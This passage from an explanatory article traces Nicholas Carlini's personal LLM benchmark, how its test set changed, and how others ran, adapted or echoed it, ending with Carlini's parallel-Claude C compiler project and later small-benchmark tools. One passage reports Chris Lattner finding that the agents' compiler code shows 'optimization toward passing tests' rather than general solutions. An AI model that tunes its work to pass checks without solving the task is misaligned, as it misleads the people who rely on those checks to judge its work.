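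But the test set changed. The count in the README was still nearly 100 tests in May 2024, Willison reported over 100 that November, and the grid has 140 rows. Some of this growth may only reflect different ways of counting, since a file with two versions of a task could count as one test or two. Carlini also changed existing tests, as in the uuencode and C-expression examples.

GPT-4o's score could have stayed steady despite such changes if their effects cancelled out. For example, correcting the capital letters in the uuencode check would raise its score, and adding a few very hard tests would lower it.

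GPT-4o's score could also stay the same while the test set became easier or harder for a stronger model. Suppose Carlini had 100 tests in May 2024 and then added 40, of which GPT-4o passes 19 and DeepSeek passes 36. GPT-4o would go from 49 out of 100 to 68 out of 140, which is still 49%. DeepSeek would need to pass only 64 of the original tests to reach its total of 100, or 71%. The best score on the original tests would then have risen from 49% to 64%, so the published scores of 49% and 71% would overstate the improvement by seven points. These numbers are invented, but the two published snapshots don't rule out something similar.

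The two GPT-4o scores may also belong to different versions of the model. The grid lists "gpt-4o" without a version date, though it gives one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and OpenAI released updated versions under that name during 2024. A slightly better GPT-4o on a slightly harder set of tests could also have scored 48%.

Nor can GPT-4o's steady score rule out that the newer models had trained on the published tests.

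A cleaner comparison would use only the unchanged tests or rerun the 2024 models on the 2025 version. Carlini's framework can do either if the commit hash for each score is known, but the README lists its scores without commit hashes.

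## How others received, copied and extended it

Grayson Adkins published the earliest detailed outside run found, in a notebook dated 28 March 2024, five weeks after the release. Adkins tested Mistral 7B, a small open model, compressed to use less memory. In the log, the model passed two of the 32 completed tests, the hello-world program and a fix to code that uses the machine-learning library PyTorch. On the next test, the framework started a C program that did not finish, and someone stopped the run by hand. The code that launched the program set no time limit, so one endless loop could hold up the whole benchmark.

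Two passes in 32 is about 6%, but the set-up may have caused some of the failures. The error trace shows the C program running in a folder called "fakedocker", so the framework was running code directly on the rented machine, even though the settings file names Podman. Carlini's container includes software that some tests need. For example, two of the failed tests require a Rust program, and no model could pass them on a machine without a Rust compiler. The notebook's instructions also set GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, although Carlini had found it slightly less reliable than GPT-4 Turbo.

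The set-up can't easily explain every failure. Mistral failed the questions about Python's `~` operator and about AutoModel, for which the framework only has to find a name in the model's reply. Every model in Carlini's spring 2025 grid passed the `~` question on every run. The log lists Mistral's ID as "None", apparently because Adkins had entered it under the wrong label, but the server must have answered anyway, since the hello-world test passed.

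Adkins also entered settings for two other open models, Mixtral 8x7B and OpenChat 3.5, but the notebook has no results for them. The notebook ends with Carlini's own results page as an example. The run is poor evidence about Mistral 7B, but it shows that an outsider could get the framework to work on a model Carlini had not included. Adkins did this with an extension by Trelis Research for testing any model that accepts requests in OpenAI's format.

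### Stars, forks and praise

By 14 May 2024, the repository had 780 stars and 56 forks, according to Ecosyste.ms. Stars are bookmarks and don't measure use. A fork is a copy of the repository under another user's account. Some people make one to build something of their own, but outsiders also normally need one to propose a change to the original, so the fork count doesn't measure how many new benchmarks were built from it.

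Bug reports and proposed changes are better evidence of use, because they come from people who looked at the code closely enough to report problems or fix them. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / carlini / yet-another-applied-llm-benchmark issue stats* lists 23 issues from 12 people, six of them from one account, and 13 proposed changes from 11 people, ten of which were merged. The page has no date, but it places all of this activity within the preceding year, so the count cannot come from much later than early 2025.

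The best-known endorsements came from people who don't say they ran it. In August 2024, the hosts of Latent Space told listeners to "get to forking the repo". One of them liked the idea of mining old chats for tests, but he now did much of his work in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in model, so less of it appeared in his chat history. In November, Willison called Carlini's notation "fascinating" and explained the Python methods behind its arrows.

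### A benchmark made of failures

The fullest adaptation found is by the programmer Edward Yang, who blogs as ezyang and described it in April 2025. Yang was frustrated by online arguments about which model was best for coding. Google had just released Gemini 2.5 Pro with scores on three coding benchmarks, based on programming contests, teaching exercises, and bug fixes to existing projects. Yang thought these covered only a small part of what people want from a model, and took Carlini's benchmark as proof that a personal alternative could work.

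When Yang is coding with a model and its first attempt fails, he considers adding a task. He finds writing the check the hardest part, but by then he has a failing program and some way of knowing that it is wrong. He can turn that into a check, and a model can often write it for him.

One of Yang's tasks, `agg_to_text`, began when he wanted to convert a recording of a terminal session into a series of plain-text frames. The only converter he knew of, agg, produced animated GIFs, so he gave a model agg's source code and asked for a program that outputs text instead. The timing is difficult because a terminal's contents can change many times in quick succession, and agg has its own rules for grouping those changes into frames. The model's program did not follow these rules exactly. When Yang explained the grouping in the prompt, the model got it right, but he left the explanation out of the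 test because he thought a model given the source code shouldn't need it. If models start to pass the test easily, he can make it harder by leaving out the source code.

Carlini's pass rate roughly estimates how often a model can handle the checkable part of his requests. Because Yang adds only failed tasks, Yang's score instead estimates how many past failures a model can now fix, and it does not show whether a new model has become worse at things the old one could do.

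Suppose a user's current model handles 90% of requests and the benchmark consists of the other 10%. A new model passes half of the benchmark. If it can also do everything the old model could, it handles 95% of all requests. But if it can do only nine-tenths of what the old model could, it handles 0.9 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 86%, and the user would be worse off switching.

Chance also makes later results look better than they should. Models vary from one attempt to the next, so some tasks get in because of an unlucky failure. Judging by its results in Carlini's grid, GPT-4o would fail about 73 of the 140 tests in a single run. It would be expected to pass about 10.5 of those on a second run, a number equal to the variance of its score. So if Yang's rule had picked out GPT-4o's failures from a single run, the same model would score about 14% on them the next day without having improved. Requiring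 several failures before adding a task would reduce the problem.

Yang's rule suits his purpose better than it suits comparing models. He wanted to know whether his changes to a coding tool's standing instructions had any effect, and tasks the model already passes can't show an improvement.

### Tests from existing projects

The strongest criticism found also comes from Yang, although he presents it as a limit to overcome. He confirms that Carlini's approach works well when one prompt should produce one complete program, but most of his requests are for changes to existing projects. A benchmark without such requests misses most of his work, which is a serious problem for a test meant to reflect what its owner does. Yang suggests two remedies.

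The first is the codebase task. The user records the project's Git commit when they ask for a feature. To test a new model later, they restore the project to that commit and give the model and its coding tool the same request. They usually need to run the result, so they also have to recreate the project's original dependencies. Lockfiles, which list the exact version of each component, help with this. The method stays close to real work, but Yang calls it the heavyweight option.

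Yang's other suggestion, the transcript task, needs only the conversation up to the point where the model went wrong. The user sends this to a model and examines its next reply. His example is a model that keeps wrapping code in `try` and `except` blocks that hide errors. A program can look for such blocks in the reply without running the code, so the user doesn't need the rest of the project. The user would still need the whole project to check that the code works.

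Transcripts are less suitable for comparing models. The earlier turns contain one model's choices, and another model might have read different files or taken a different approach and never reached that point. Yang expects the problem to be worse with transcripts from reasoning models. He thinks the method works best for testing a change to the instructions while keeping the model fixed. It also requires a coding tool that reveals the full prompt it sends to the model, which rules out most popular closed-source editors. The move from chat windows to editors, which the Latent Space host described, therefore makes this kind of test harder to collect.

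Yang had started adapting Carlini's framework for both kinds of task and searching his chat logs for misbehaviour, but he had not yet worked out how to turn what he found into a test. The post includes no scores.

### Testing ordinary requests

In August 2025, Graham King tried something close to the opposite of Yang's rule. King's *Evaluating LLMs for my personal use case* doesn't mention Carlini but starts from the same kind of material, in this case 130 real prompts saved in a command-line history. King chose 13 of them, ran them on 11 model configurations, and read the answers without knowing which model had written each.

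Nearly every model got nearly everything right, so King chose between them mainly on cost and speed. King had previously thought Gemini 2.5 Pro the best model, but found its answers "often quite poor" when reading them blind. Reasoning rarely helped, except with a poem, whereas the three leading models in Carlini's grid from the same year were all reasoning models. The difference is probably because King asked easier questions, such as how to make cold brew coffee and whom Louisiana is named after.

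King's experience shows why Yang collects failures, since a fair sample of easy requests may not separate the models at all. But learning that all the models are good enough, so the cheap one will do, is useful to someone choosing between them, and a benchmark made only of failures would have hidden it. King also kept questions that Carlini's rules would exclude, which meant reading every answer, and remarks that there is no obvious way to grade eleven recipes for blackened seasoning.

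### Carlini's compiler project

Willison, in *12 posts tagged "nicholas-carlini"*, wrote on 5 February 2026 that he was struggling to find tasks that Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.6 could do and its predecessor couldn't. He said the most convincing demonstration he had seen was one Carlini published that day.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes setting 16 copies of Opus 4.6 to work on a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. Each copy worked in its own container and claimed a task by writing a file to a shared repository, so that two copies wouldn't do the same job. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

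Carlini presents the project as a "capability benchmark" and says he used it across the whole Claude 4 series. The earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. He doesn't mention the 2024 benchmark, which was meant to measure everyday usefulness. In this project he was looking for the limit of what models could "just barely achieve", to prepare for what they would later do reliably.

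The comparison between models is informal. Carlini gives no budget or set-up for the earlier attempts, and he says most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the environment the models worked in. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from that work.

The compiler agents also used test results to decide what to do next, so a careless check could have sent them in the wrong direction for days, whereas in the 2024 benchmark it might only have passed one wrong program. Carlini writes that this is why the checks had to be nearly perfect. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug in the Linux kernel, he had an established compiler, GCC, build most of the kernel's files and left only a random selection to Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve that selection, and different agents could work on different bugs.

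Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, reviewed the code later that month. In the passage that Willison quotes, Lattner is impressed overall but finds design choices that suggest "optimization toward passing tests" rather than general solutions. His criticism matters for anyone who tests long projects this way, because even a 99% pass rate may overstate how well the compiler would handle code outside the tests.

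### A simpler tool for small tests

On 31 July 2026, Willison announced a tool for building small sets of tests, which he made with the research lab Prime Radiant (Willison, 2026, *smevals*). It was his third attempt, and he doesn't mention Carlini's tool. The tests are folders of plain settings files. A user can ask a coding agent to read the instructions and write these files, which reduces the labour that Yang complained of. Each test can compare system prompts or coding tools as well as models, so Yang could also use it to check his own instructions, as he wanted to do.

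The tool stores a model's answers separately from their grades. If a user finds a mistake in a check, such as the capital-letter problem in Carlini's uuencode test, they can correct it and regrade the old answers without paying for new ones. Users still have to write good checks themselves. Willison's example asks for haiku but tests only whether the reply has exactly three non-empty lines, so other three-line text would also pass.

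### How many people made their own

Carlini hoped for hundreds of personal benchmarks. Yang's is the only new benchmark found to build openly on his. Yang also hoped for a "Wikipedia of Coding Benchmarks", from which programmers could pick the problems relevant to them, but no such collection has turned up.

Other people have published small benchmarks without any visible connection to Carlini. akitaonrails' *llm benchmarks*, a series by one developer, was still covering new models in August 2026. Qwen 3.8 Max's score there rose from 51 to 92 after the model stopped inventing features of a particular Ruby library. A personal benchmark is meant to capture this kind of improvement, which is valuable to someone who uses the library and much less so to anyone else.

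Many of the others use tasks that their makers invented for testing. *Personal evaluation of LLMs, through chess* urges people to run and share their own evaluations, but uses chess as a test of reasoning. Willison, in *46 posts tagged "evals"*, collects several more, including his own well-known request for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle and a set of 30 similar prompts by Tom Gally. The drawings are easy to share and fun to look at, but few people need them, so these prompts don't do what Carlini had in mind. Tests for a particular kind of practical work seem to be scarcer. When Dave Guarino published one in 2025 on applying for US food assistance, Willison wrote that such tests were "still pretty rare".

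The pelican test also bears on Carlini's worry that developers train for tests they know about. In July 2026, Dylan Castillo had seven models draw eight animals on six kinds of vehicle, three times each, for about 1,000 drawings. Willison reports that Castillo found no evidence that any model drew pelicans on bicycles better than its other drawings would predict. Fame does not seem to have made the test detectably less reliable, though a question with one short correct answer would be easier to memorise than a drawing.

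Public sources can't show how many people keep private benchmarks. There could be hundreds. Keeping a benchmark private protects it from contamination, and real requests often contain code or personal details that their owners wouldn't publish. But Carlini also wanted to look up other people's results, which requires people to publish their benchmarks or scores, and based on the evidence found, few seem to have done so.
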